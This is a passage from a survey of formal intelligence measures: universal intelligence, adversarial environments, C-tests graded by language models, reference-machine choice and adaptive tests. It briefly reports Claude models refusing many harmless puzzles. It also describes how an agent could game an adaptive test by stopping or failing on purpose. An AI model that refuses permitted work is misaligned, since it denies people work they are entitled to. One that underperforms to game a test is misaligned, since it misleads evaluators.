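Cohen and colleagues suggest a more modest goal: doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from doing so. In the long run it matches or exceeds the mentor's performance, and the chance that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. It can still miss something that the mentor never tries, and it is only as safe as the mentor.

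### An environment built against the agent

Agents can also fail in environments without traps. For every computable agent without randomness, there is an environment that computes the agent's next action and rewards every action except that one, much like Hibbard's evader with a built-in copy of its opponent. The agent earns nothing, while a different agent could earn the full reward in every round. This is why Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent had to be incomputable.

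Such an environment can be built from little more than the agent's own program. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used this fact to determine how complex a predictor must be to pass every sequence in a class. His class n contains every infinite bit sequence that a program of at most n bits can produce. A predictor passes a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, the standard that Hibbard later used.

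For any predictor p, Legg takes the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's prediction. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few instructions for running it and reversing its output, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where the constant c is the same for every predictor. If p passes class n, its nemesis must lie outside the class, which gives

K(p) > n − c.

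A predictor that passes class 1,000 therefore needs a program of about 1,000 bits or more. Randomizing the predictor doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

Legg also proved that roughly n bits are enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that produce output forever. In round k, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 bits. From some round on, these are exactly the h programs that produce output forever, and the predictor follows the first one that matches the sequence so far. It needs h to determine when to stop waiting for the other programs. Writing down h takes about n bits plus a term of order log n. But no general method can calculate h, so the proof shows that the predictor exists without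 showing how to find it.

A predictor with a low class level can still learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million irregular bits followed by zeros, but fails on the far simpler sequence of all ones.

Legg then showed that for large n, no one can prove that a particular predictor passes class n. Given any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, a program can search through all its proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor passes class n, then print that predictor. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to specify n, which takes about 29 bits if n is a million. If the search succeeded, this short program would print a predictor that needs about a million bits, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, proof becomes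 impossible once n is "in the order of 1000".

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a high class level, but it arises only when the classes are bounded by program length alone. The hard sequences are practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, however long the sequence's program is. Hibbard bounds running time or the number of states instead, which let him prove that certain predictors pass his classes.

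If complexity means program length, a long program doesn't guarantee a predictor a high class level. For any time limit, Hibbard constructed an evader that eventually beats every predictor that stays within that limit. The evader's program must specify the limit, but specifying 2ⁿ steps takes very few bits. Every predictor that stays within 2ⁿ steps therefore fails in a fairly simple environment, however long its own program is.

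Lattimore and Hutter point out that an environment built against one agent is a single, rather artificial case, and that the world generally isn't adversarial. They make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents, which could start an arms race in complexity. A user who expects opponents to study the agent should therefore take the worst case seriously, but someone predicting the weather probably doesn't need to worry about it.

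### When an average equals the worst case

An average weighted by the universal prior can reflect the worst case instead of hiding it. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, considered the running time of algorithms. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for a typical list of n items, but proportional to n² for some lists, typically those already sorted or nearly so. If every order is equally likely, these lists are too rare to affect the average. But they have short descriptions, so the universal prior gives them a lot of weight, and Quicksort's average also becomes proportional to n².

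Li and Vitanyi proved that the same happens with every algorithm that always finishes. For each input length n, a program can run the algorithm on all inputs of that length and find the first one that takes the longest. It can therefore describe a weighting that gives this one input all the weight of its length. The universal prior gives every object at least 1/c of the weight that this other weighting gives it, so the worst input has at least 1/c of the total weight at its length. Hence

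average time ≥ worst-case time / c.

The constant c doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the worst inputs. If that program took 20 bits, c would be about a million. For a list of a billion items, n² is 10¹⁸. A millionth of that is 10¹², which is still larger than n log n, at about 3 × 10¹⁰, so the worst case still determines the average.

Much of this argument carries over to agents. If each environment of a given size is a finite game, a program that contains the agent can search for the environment where the agent's regret is greatest. That environment then has at least 1/c of the total weight of environments of that size, where c is about 2 to the power K(π) for an agent π. But running times can grow without limit and eventually outweigh any constant. Regret never exceeds 1, so a guarantee that average regret is at least a millionth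 of the worst is very weak.

The environment that simulates π and makes it fail has a weight of about 2^(−K(π)), up to a constant factor. For an agent with a 10-bit program, that weight could be as much as a thousandth of the scale, or about a billionth if the instructions for making the agent fail take another 20 bits. For an agent with a million-bit program, the weight is about 2^(−1,000,000), too small to make a visible difference to Υ.

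This environment has infinitely many variations, such as one that starts frustrating the agent only in round 50. But if a fixed program can extract π from all of them, their combined weight is at most a constant times 2^(−K(π)). This follows from the same theorem about the universal prior that limits the weight of a whole level of complexity.

An agent's complexity protects it only from environments that have to contain a complete copy of it. Suppose a million-bit agent permanently gives up on any action that has failed a hundred times. An environment can exploit this habit by making the best action fail a hundred times before it starts to succeed. The environment's program doesn't need to include the rest of the agent, so it may be quite short, and its weight doesn't depend on how complex the agent is.

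## Complexity, difficulty and success curves

The simplicity-weighted average and the class level both sort environments by complexity, but a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter's extreme example is an environment that takes a very long program to describe but gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so a random agent does as well there as AIXI. This environment has almost no weight in Υ, and if program length bounds the classes, it belongs only to very high ones. Similarly, in Hibbard's classes, an evader that wastes a great deal of time and then plays 0 in every round is in a high class but easy to predict.

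A short rule can also be hard to satisfy. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 to an agent that types a factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 other than 1 and the number itself. The environment's program is very short, but the smallest such factor is 193,707,721. A program that contains this factor needs about 28 bits to store it. A program that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on takes about 2²⁸ steps, which also adds about 28 bits to its Levin complexity, Kt. Number theory shortens the search, but this saves only a few bits. With a larger exponent, the environment's program grows by only a few bits, while the factors can be hundreds of digits long.

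The factoring example works only if running time counts. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, notes that an environment's complexity is roughly an upper limit on the complexity of a good policy for it. A policy can contain the environment's program and use it to try every possibility, so an environment with a short program has a short solution if the solution's running time is unlimited.

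Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because they want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor. Such agents favour simple guesses about an unfamiliar environment, whether or not simple environments are easy to do well in.

Like Hibbard, Hernández-Orallo objects that weighting by complexity makes a few environments count too much. His example in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) uses programs written in fixed-size characters, one of which is reserved to mark the end. With 4-bit characters, 15 are usable, and the combined weight of all programs of a given length falls by a sixteenth with each additional character. Half of the total weight then belongs to programs of 44 bits or fewer. With 12-bit characters, half belongs to programs of up to about 34,000 bits. Short programs still count for more, but he thinks a tester would want to give difficult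 tasks at least as much weight as easy ones.

He also says that the weights have to fall geometrically for the sum to be finite. That is a mistake, because the stand-in level weights of 1/(n (log₂ n)²) fall much more slowly and still have a finite sum. But his main complaint still holds, since those weights also favour the low levels.

Another problem with the heavy tail of Υ is that many long programs behave like short ones with irrelevant detail added. Suppose the first observation in the Two Coins Game includes an irregular million-digit number that never matters. The environment's complexity is now more than three million bits, but the best policy is as simple as before. There is one such game for every number, so these games have a share of the weight at every high level of complexity, just as the echo tests do.

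Some of the weight on complex environments therefore falls on easy ones. The combination locks do become harder as they become more complex, but they hardly affect any agent's score. So an agent that gets much of its Υ from complex environments may do so mostly through short, widely useful skills such as copying and ignoring irrelevant detail.

### Reporting a curve

A third way to score agents is to group tasks by difficulty and plot an agent's average result in each group as a curve. The earlier example of four agents and thirty environments can illustrate this if the environments' levels now stand for difficulty instead of complexity. The table gives the share of environments that each agent passes at each level.

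| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Area under the curve | Last level before any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The area under the curve is the sum of the four shares, which amounts to an average that weights all levels equally. Someone who prefers other weights, such as the earlier ones under which A and D tie, can apply them to the same four numbers. The point where the curve first drops below 1 gives the class level. The curve also shows that A has a gap on level 2 and that B's success ends abruptly after level 2, but not which level 2 environments A failed.

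A success curve depends on how the tester measures difficulty. METR's time horizons use the time a task takes skilled people, and a set of general scales published in *Nature* rates the demands of each task. Hernández-Orallo's tests use the complexity of the solution rather than that of the task itself.

### The C-test

In the C-test of 1998, a subject sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to give the next letter. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado measured the difficulty of each series by its Kt, which they found by searching through the programs of a very simple computer.

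The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9. It moves forward three letters at a time, so the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g). With a Kt of 14, the series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d is more complex still, and the right answer is another d.

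Any series can continue in any way if the rule is complicated enough, as 2, 4, 6, 8, 58 shows. The C-test therefore admits a series only if it is "unquestionable", meaning that no other program of similar length fits the visible letters but continues differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example of a, b, b, c, c. The rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" continues it with d. The two rules are about equally simple, so the test rejects the series. He criticises *SuperARC* for having no such requirement, because a system could then lose points for a reasonable answer.

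The score adds up the results by difficulty:

score = Σ h^e × (share of correct answers at difficulty h), summed over h from 1 to H.

If e is 0, every difficulty counts equally, and the score is the area under the curve. If e is 1, a correct answer at difficulty 14 counts twice as much as one at difficulty 7.

People did worse on series with a higher Kt, and their results correlated with their IQ test scores. *C-tests revisited* calls these results preliminary, but they are encouraging because the difficulties came from a calculation about programs, not from data on what people find hard.

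### Difficulty as the length of a good policy

The C-test could use the complexity of a series as its difficulty because each puzzle is in effect its own solution. The program that generates a, d, g, j also gives the next letter. This isn't true of environments in which an agent acts. Some researchers had regarded Υ as the natural extension of the C-test to such environments, but Hernández-Orallo argues that a proper extension should use the complexity of the solution. He defines the difficulty of an environment μ as

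D(μ) = the smallest length of π, over all agents π whose expected result in μ is at least 1 − ε.

The tolerance ε keeps the definition from depending on the perfect policy. Without it, a tiny inefficiency would disqualify an otherwise excellent agent. Legg and Hutter's environment that always gives full reward now has the lowest possible difficulty, and one that never gives any reward has infinite difficulty.

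By definition, an agent can't succeed in an environment whose difficulty exceeds the agent's length. If an 80-bit agent succeeds in an environment, for example, that environment's difficulty is at most 80. Every agent's curve therefore eventually falls to zero, so the area under it is finite even if all levels of difficulty have the same weight. The area can be infinite if complexity defines the levels, because a short agent can pass echo tests of any complexity.

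For environments, the aggregation formula becomes

score(π) = Σ w(h) × S(π, h), summed over all difficulties h.

Here w(h) is the weight that the tester gives to difficulty h, and S(π, h) is the share of the environments of difficulty h in which π succeeds. Infinitely many environments can have the same short solution, so the share can't count them all equally. Hernández-Orallo uses the universal prior again:

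S(π, h) = (sum of 2^(−K(μ)) where π succeeds) ÷ (sum of 2^(−K(μ)) over all μ of difficulty h).

The prior now affects only an environment's weight relative to others of the same difficulty. The echo tests are all at low difficulty levels, however long their strings are, so they can't add to a score for difficult tasks. But the simplest environments still get most of the weight within each level.

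An agent may be unable to find a solution even if it is short. In each HeavenHell environment, the solution is a single first move, so both environments have very low difficulty, although no agent can pass both. Every agent's curve therefore drops below full success near the start, so the class-like threshold is useless, but the area under the curve remains useful. A lock with a ten-bit combination is also easy by this definition, although nearly every agent that doesn't know the combination fails to open it.

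The factoring game's difficulty is also oddly low, because a program that searches for a factor is short even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. Hernández-Orallo therefore considers adding the logarithm of running time to program length, as Kt does. One justification is Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs many programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a solution of L bits that runs for t steps within about 2^L × t steps. The logarithm of that bound is L + log₂ t, the quantity that Kt minimises. If this sum is 30 bits, the solution takes at most about a billion steps to find, and each extra bit doubles the limit.

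When difficulty includes running time, however, an agent's curve no longer has to reach zero, because a very short program can solve a very difficult task by running for a very long time. To address this, Hernández-Orallo suggests either using weights that decline slightly with difficulty or limiting the number of steps.

### Capability and generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues extract two numbers from the curve. They define capability, Ψ, as the area under it. Generality measures how far the agent's successes are concentrated among the easy tasks, and they define it through a quantity called spread:

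spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread,

where H is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, calculated along the curve. An agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 10 and at nothing beyond it has a capability of 10, and the average difficulty of its successes is 5. Its spread is therefore 0 and its generality is infinite. Failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones both increase the spread.

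If each level in the table above covers one unit of difficulty, B and D both have a spread of 0, C has 0.24 and A has 1.09. So B is perfectly general but has only about half of A's capability. An agent that passed everything on level 4 and nothing else would have a capability of 1, a spread of 2.45 and a class level of 0.

To compare generality across different tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale it to run from −1 to 1. An agent that succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one scores 1, one whose success is unrelated to difficulty scores about 0, and one that succeeds only at the hardest tasks scores −1.

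They applied this to data on people, animals and machines. Among 496 people who solved 23 perceptual mazes, the average generality was 0.31, and 13% scored below 0 because they did worse on the easier mazes. For the 48 people who took the C-test, the average was 0.45. Two of the 12 computer systems in the C-test data relied on arithmetic progressions. They had high capability but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series that fitted their method and failed simple series that didn't. In one comparison, a person was more general than one of these systems but less capable.

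Psychologists have long debated Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general ability matters less among more able people. In these terms, it would mean that more capable agents tend to be less general. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the C-test, so neither supports the hypothesis. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation was negative for one measure of difficulty. It reached 0.92 in a comparison of how well humans, macaques and neural networks recognise objects, but that figure comes from only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties, which the paper says could have caused the correlation by itself.

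Low generality is hard to interpret. For example, ten rats had to distinguish a new smell from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Their success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember, so their generality was low. But this may only mean that the number of smells isn't what makes the task hard for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that average generality partly measures how well the chosen measure of difficulty explains behaviour.

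### Language models as the reference machine

The original C-test used a simple reference machine that had no built-in knowledge of the world. A program for listing the English kings and queens would have had to spell out every name, so the list would have counted as very complex. *Artificiality's First Exam* presents a new version, C-test ONE, in which the reference machine is a language model and its programs are descriptions in ordinary English. The phrase "the kings and queens of England" is then enough to specify the list.

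A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a short piece of text. Hernández-Orallo uses these probabilities to measure the length of a description. A description with a probability of 2^(−20) costs 20 bits, so common phrases are cheap and odd ones are expensive. The difficulty of a puzzle is

Kt(answer | visible terms) = the smallest value of [cost of p given the visible terms + log₂ of the number of tokens used],

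over all descriptions p that lead the model to the answer. Because the cost takes the visible terms as given, difficulty depends only on what the examinee still has to work out. A model that can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 unaided needs no description, so the cost is zero and only the running time counts.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, made up rules that combine recalled facts with operations such as reversing or interleaving words. Each sequence then had to meet three conditions:

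- **Valid:** Gemini gets the same sequence when it follows the rule repeatedly.
- **Unquestionable:** no rival rule fits the visible terms, continues differently and costs about as little as the intended rule. If a rival does, the test shows more terms. The margin equals the cost of the cheapest clause that adds an exception, so "the same rule, except for the next term" is always too expensive to count as a rival.
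- **Certified:** the reference machine produces the right continuation when it gets the visible terms and a suitable description.

Of 151 sequences, 107 were valid. The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Using its complexity values, 71 of the valid sequences were unquestionable, and it certified 51 of those.

One of the certified puzzles cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on. The 13 visible terms include only four tastes. Without help, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" instead of continuing with "umami". The hint "basic tastes" made no difference, but "5 basic tastes" worked. That hint takes 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2, so the puzzle has a Kt of 41.8 bits.

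A weak model can certify puzzles that much stronger models can't solve because it gets hints that the tested systems don't. Gemini starts with a rule and works out the sequence, Qwen3-14B checks it with a hint, and only the tested system has to discover the rule. The recorded difficulty is an upper limit because a smaller hint that nobody tried might also have worked.

### Results and limits of the new test

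Twelve language models tried each puzzle three times. An attempt counted as correct only if all of the next five terms were right. The correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Hernández-Orallo fitted a smooth curve to each model's results and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which success falls to one half. The ranking by ability had a correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers ten of the twelve models. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates this index from many benchmarks.

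| Model | Fitted success falls to 2/3 at | Fitted success falls to 1/3 at |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 88 bits | 131 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 bits | 11 bits |

Success declines gradually, so a strict class level would depend on a few unlucky failures. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the puzzle about tastes in all three attempts, which would keep its class level below 42 bits. Yet its fitted success rate stays above two thirds up to 104 bits. Someone who wants a threshold from these curves has to choose a success rate below 100%.

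The hardest puzzle has a Kt of about 380 bits, so the test has a region from 190 to 380 bits where even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, should mostly fail. This region contains only ten puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts, but with so few puzzles its true success rate there could be between 3% and 56%. The six strongest models all failed the same seven of these puzzles in most attempts. This is good evidence that a small model can certify very hard puzzles, but it doesn't show exactly where the region begins.

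It is also unclear how much Kt adds to simpler measures. Leaving out running time changes the correlation with success only from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting the characters in the lowest-Kt description of the whole sequence gives −0.70. The paper's statistical tests can't distinguish Kt from the other complexity measures, except running time alone. Kt has a clearer advantage on the harder half of the puzzles, where it matters most. Its correlation with the success of the six strongest models there was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the rule that Gemini first wrote.

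Despite the checks, three of the 51 certified puzzles allowed a simpler rule than the intended one. In one, the intended rule keeps only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five visible terms are all below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci sequence fits equally well. Without these three puzzles, the correlation between Kt and success strengthens to −0.84.

Several Claude models refused many puzzles, perhaps because the strange text looked like an attempt to get around their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model. About two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1 came from a different model, so its curve shows the combined performance of both.

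The puzzles are all in English and draw mostly on Western culture. A different reference machine could change that, but the restriction to sequences is a more serious problem for a measure of general capability. Continuing a sequence requires no exploration, and no early action can ruin later rewards, so the test leaves out much of what makes Legg and Hutter's environments difficult. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as the next step, with difficulty measured by the Kt of a good strategy instead of the length of the rules.

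## From definition to test: the reference machine and the finite sample

Program length depends on the machine that runs the programs. The C-test of 1998 used a tiny computer with three registers, C-test ONE uses a language model, and Legg and Hutter's formula, Υ, works with any universal machine. Anyone who wants a score has to pick a machine and then estimate the score from a limited number of trials, although Υ covers infinitely many environments and even a small class of environments can contain millions.

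### A machine built for chess

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a suitable machine can make Υ depend almost entirely on one environment. Suppose somebody wants that environment to be chess. They start from an ordinary universal machine and build a new one with three rules:

- The program "1" runs chess.
- A program that starts with between 1 and 20 zeros, followed by a 1, produces nothing.
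- A program that starts with 21 zeros runs whatever follows on the ordinary machine.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run every program of the ordinary machine with 21 zeros in front. But chess now has a one-bit program and so a weight of 1/2. The programs for all other environments begin with 21 zeros, so their weights add up to at most 2^(−21), or about one in two million. For every agent,

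½ × value in chess ≤ Υ ≤ ½ × value in chess + 2^(−21).

If Deep Blue won every game, its Υ on this reference machine would be at least 1/2, which is about the highest possible score. A system that mastered everything except chess would score less than 1/2,000,000.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter construct machines that favour a policy instead of an environment. They start with any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. They add an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. This environment gets a weight of 1/2. The usual mixture gets a much smaller weight, say 1/200, which is enough to keep the machine universal.

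With these weights, an agent that departs from the policy can expect at most 1/101 of the highest possible reward. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than about 1% of the maximum. Experience doesn't change this, because both parts of the mixture make the same predictions while AIXI follows the policy. Leike and Hutter call the weighting a "dogmatic prior" because it makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy to avoid "hell", where the reward is zero forever.

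With a small enough weight on the usual mixture, the chosen policy scores almost as high as any agent can on this machine. An AIXI built for a dogmatic machine behaves almost exactly like the chosen policy in every environment, so if that policy scores terribly on an ordinary machine, this AIXI does too. AIXI is certain to have the highest Υ only if the same machine supplies both its beliefs and the weights of the test.

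### Simple machines and mixtures of machines

Legg and Hutter expect the translator between two reasonable machines to be short. Hibbard notes in the 2009 version of his paper that they also discussed limiting the complexity of the reference machine.

A limit on complexity could exclude the chess machine, because any description of it has to include the rules of chess. But it might not exclude every dogmatic machine, because "always pull the left lever" takes only a few bits to describe, and the recipe for punishing departures is short too. Measuring the complexity of the candidate machines also requires a reference machine. Leike and Hutter write that there is no answer in sight to the question of which machine is the right one.

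A tester can instead choose a machine for the tasks it makes simple. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe much of the physical world and similar numbers usually lead to similar results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* points out that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would bring the test closer to real life but would be harder to build. A tester who chooses a machine this way is open about which tasks they think matter, and others can dispute that judgement.

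A tester who averages over all universal machines instead of choosing one still has to choose the machines' weights. For sequence prediction, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives every universal machine a weight and mixes the machines' priors in those proportions. The mixtures that can be made this way are exactly the priors of single universal machines. A tester who gave nearly all the weight to a machine with a strange bias would get a mixture with nearly the same bias.

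The mixture can learn from data, however. If it gives a weight of 2^(−100) to the machine that generated a collection of sequences, its total excess error stays below 100 bits however large the collection is. With a thousand sequences, the average is below 0.1 bits per sequence. A test designer could similarly try fitting the weights of environments to a collection of real tasks. The score would depend on the collection, but a collection of tasks is easier to inspect than a universal machine.

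### How far each score can move

The two measures react differently to a change of machine. Suppose that the complexity of every environment on machine A is within c bits of its complexity on machine B. Each environment's weight on B is then between 2^(−c) and 2^c times its weight on A. No value is negative, so the same limits apply to the whole sum:

2^(−c) × Υ_A ≤ Υ_B ≤ 2^c × Υ_A.

Changing the reference machine could divide one agent's Υ by 2^c and multiply another's by 2^c. Their order is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the higher Υ is more than 2^(2c) times the lower one.

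For class levels, let K set the bound on each class. An agent with level n on machine A passes every environment whose complexity there is at most n. Any environment with a complexity of at most n − c on B is one of these, so the agent's level on B is at least n − c. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives

L_A − c ≤ L_B ≤ L_A + c.

Two agents whose levels are more than 2c apart therefore keep their order.

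In the earlier example with two levers, the environment that rewards the left lever takes 3 bits and the other takes 5. On a second machine that reverses these lengths, c is 2. An agent that always pulls left drops from a Υ of 1/8 to 1/32 and from class level 4 to 2. An agent that always pulls right rises by the same amounts, so both measures reverse the order of the two agents. The limits rule out a reversal in Υ only when one agent's Υ is more than 16 times the other's, and a reversal in level only when the levels differ by more than 4. On the first machine, the left-pulling agent's Υ was only 4 times as high and its level only 2 higher.

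If c is 10, the guarantee for averages applies only when the higher Υ is more than a million times the lower one, and there may be no two agents that far apart. Suppose an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does takes k bits. Every agent then has a Υ of at least 2^(−k), and none can score above 1, so no agent's Υ is more than 2^k times another's. Once c reaches half of k, the guarantee covers no pair of agents. Such an environment is about as simple as environments get, and if it took 10 bits, a difference of 5 bits between the machines would be enough to exclude every pair.

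The guarantee for class levels is empty if no agent gets above level 2c. Traps such as HeavenHell keep every agent below a level of a few bits, so if the classes include traps, this guarantee fails about as early. Without traps, it can apply at higher levels. If c is 200 bits, the guarantee covers pairs in which one agent has a level above 400. Legg's classes of sequences allow such levels, but the predictors that reach them are long, and beyond some point nobody can prove that they work.

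Rankings may stay the same under changes that neither guarantee covers, but somebody has to check this by experiment. Hibbard's classes of finite-state machines avoid the problem altogether, because counting an evader's states doesn't require a universal machine.

### When equal weights make every agent equal

A tester can weight the environments in a finite class equally, so that none dominates. But the resulting average may not distinguish between agents at all.

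Hibbard proved this for environments that are finite-state machines. Each is a table that lists, for every state and every action, the next state, an observation and a reward. He assumes that an environment never returns to a state it has left, and that all tables with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of all possible rewards.

A game with two rounds and two levers shows why. The environment is in one state in round 1 and another in round 2, and in each state each lever pays either 0 or 1. A table of these payoffs has four entries, so there are sixteen possible tables. Whichever lever an agent pulls in round 1, it pays in eight of them. The round 2 payoffs are independent of what the agent sees in round 1, so the second pull also pays in half the tables. Averaged over all sixteen tables, every agent earns a total of 1, including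 one that tries to learn.

If the environment stays in the same state, an agent can benefit from learning. There are now only four tables, one for each combination of rewards from the two levers. An agent that always pulls left still earns an average of 1. An agent that starts with left and switches if it gets nothing earns an average of 1.25, because after a success it is sure of another.

Requiring success in every environment doesn't distinguish between the agents in the sixteen-table game either, because every agent that doesn't act at random fails on the table that rewards only the levers it doesn't pull.

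Hibbard argues that his assumption is plausible because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the physical universe never returns to exactly the same state. People can still predict it because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful average must favour environments whose past helps predict their future, which is the idea behind weighting by program length.

On some reference machines, simplicity weights fail to distinguish between agents. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine on which all agents tie when only the first m rounds count. If there are two possible actions, each program begins with m extra bits that determine in which rounds the machine swaps them. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so both actions have the same expected result. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

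### Sampling programs

A practical advantage of Υ is that a tester can draw environments at random without calculating their weights, because coin tosses already produce short programs more often than long ones. In 2011, Legg and Veness used this method for a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs, let an agent interact with each for a fixed number of rounds and averaged the rewards.

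Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. In each round, a program can read the agent's recent actions and has to write a reward and an observation. They scaled the rewards to lie between −100 and 100. Some programs never finish a round, so they discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps. About 90% stayed within the limit. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of 0.

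AIQ counts every program that produces an environment, whereas Υ counts only the shortest, so AIQ avoids the search for the shortest program. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. The simplest acted at random. The next, Freq, tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-term reward expected from each action after each observation. The last, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI and plans by simulating possible futures.

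In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly. More simulations consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8.

Each score came from 10,000 samples, except for MC-AIXI, which was too slow. With rewards between −100 and 100, the standard error of a simple average of 10,000 samples is at most 1 point. This limit holds whether there are a trillion environments or infinitely many, so estimating an average takes comparatively few samples. But the sample provides little information about any particular complex environment, because one with a weight of a millionth has only a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 draws.

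Many of the sampled environments were simple. Almost 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, though a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

To check whether the choice of reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, reversed the order of observation and reward, and allowed more computing time. None of these changes altered the overall results. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the choice matters little, because all these machines are variants of BF and a short program can translate between any two of them. A Lisp-like machine would be a much harder test. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point, though they take some comfort in BF being the first machine they tried.

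### A test that can stop at any time

AIQ gives every agent the same mix of environments, so many are too hard for a weak agent and many are too easy for a strong one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) had proposed a test that adapts to the agent and produces a score whenever someone stops it.

To distinguish between agents, the test includes only environments where an agent can, at every point, affect its total reward within a set number of actions. This excludes HeavenHell, where no action after the first affects reward, but an agent may still end up permanently in a worse part of an environment if its actions there affect its reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected total of 0. The test measures complexity with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to program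 length.

The test begins with complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose an environment of about the current complexity that the agent hasn't met.
2. Let the agent act until the time limit, and record its average reward, r.
3. Multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2, and the time limit by 1.5.

The score is the average of all the recorded rewards. The test presents increasingly complex environments, as a class test would, but a failure only moves the agent to simpler ones, and later successes can make up for it.

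An agent could make one random move and, if it earned a reward, stop acting to protect its average. To try to prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ignore more of the agent's latest actions the longer it has been idle. If the last action came halfway through the time allowed, only the first half of the actions count.

An agent could also do well in an easy environment and then fail slightly on purpose to get another easy one. Step 3 discourages this, because a small failure lowers the complexity only a little, but it doesn't remove the incentive completely. A reward of 1 multiplies the complexity by 1.5 and a reward of −2/3 reverses that increase, so an agent that alternates between them stays at the same level with an average reward of 1/6. The agent can't do this forever, because the test never repeats an environment and eventually runs out of easy ones.

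The time limit causes a more serious problem for slow agents. It starts at a microsecond and stays below a second for the first 35 environments, so a person who needs a second to act gets 0 in all of them. The limit reaches two minutes in the 47th environment, after about six minutes of testing. Even with a perfect result in the last 12 of these 47, the person would score only about 0.26.

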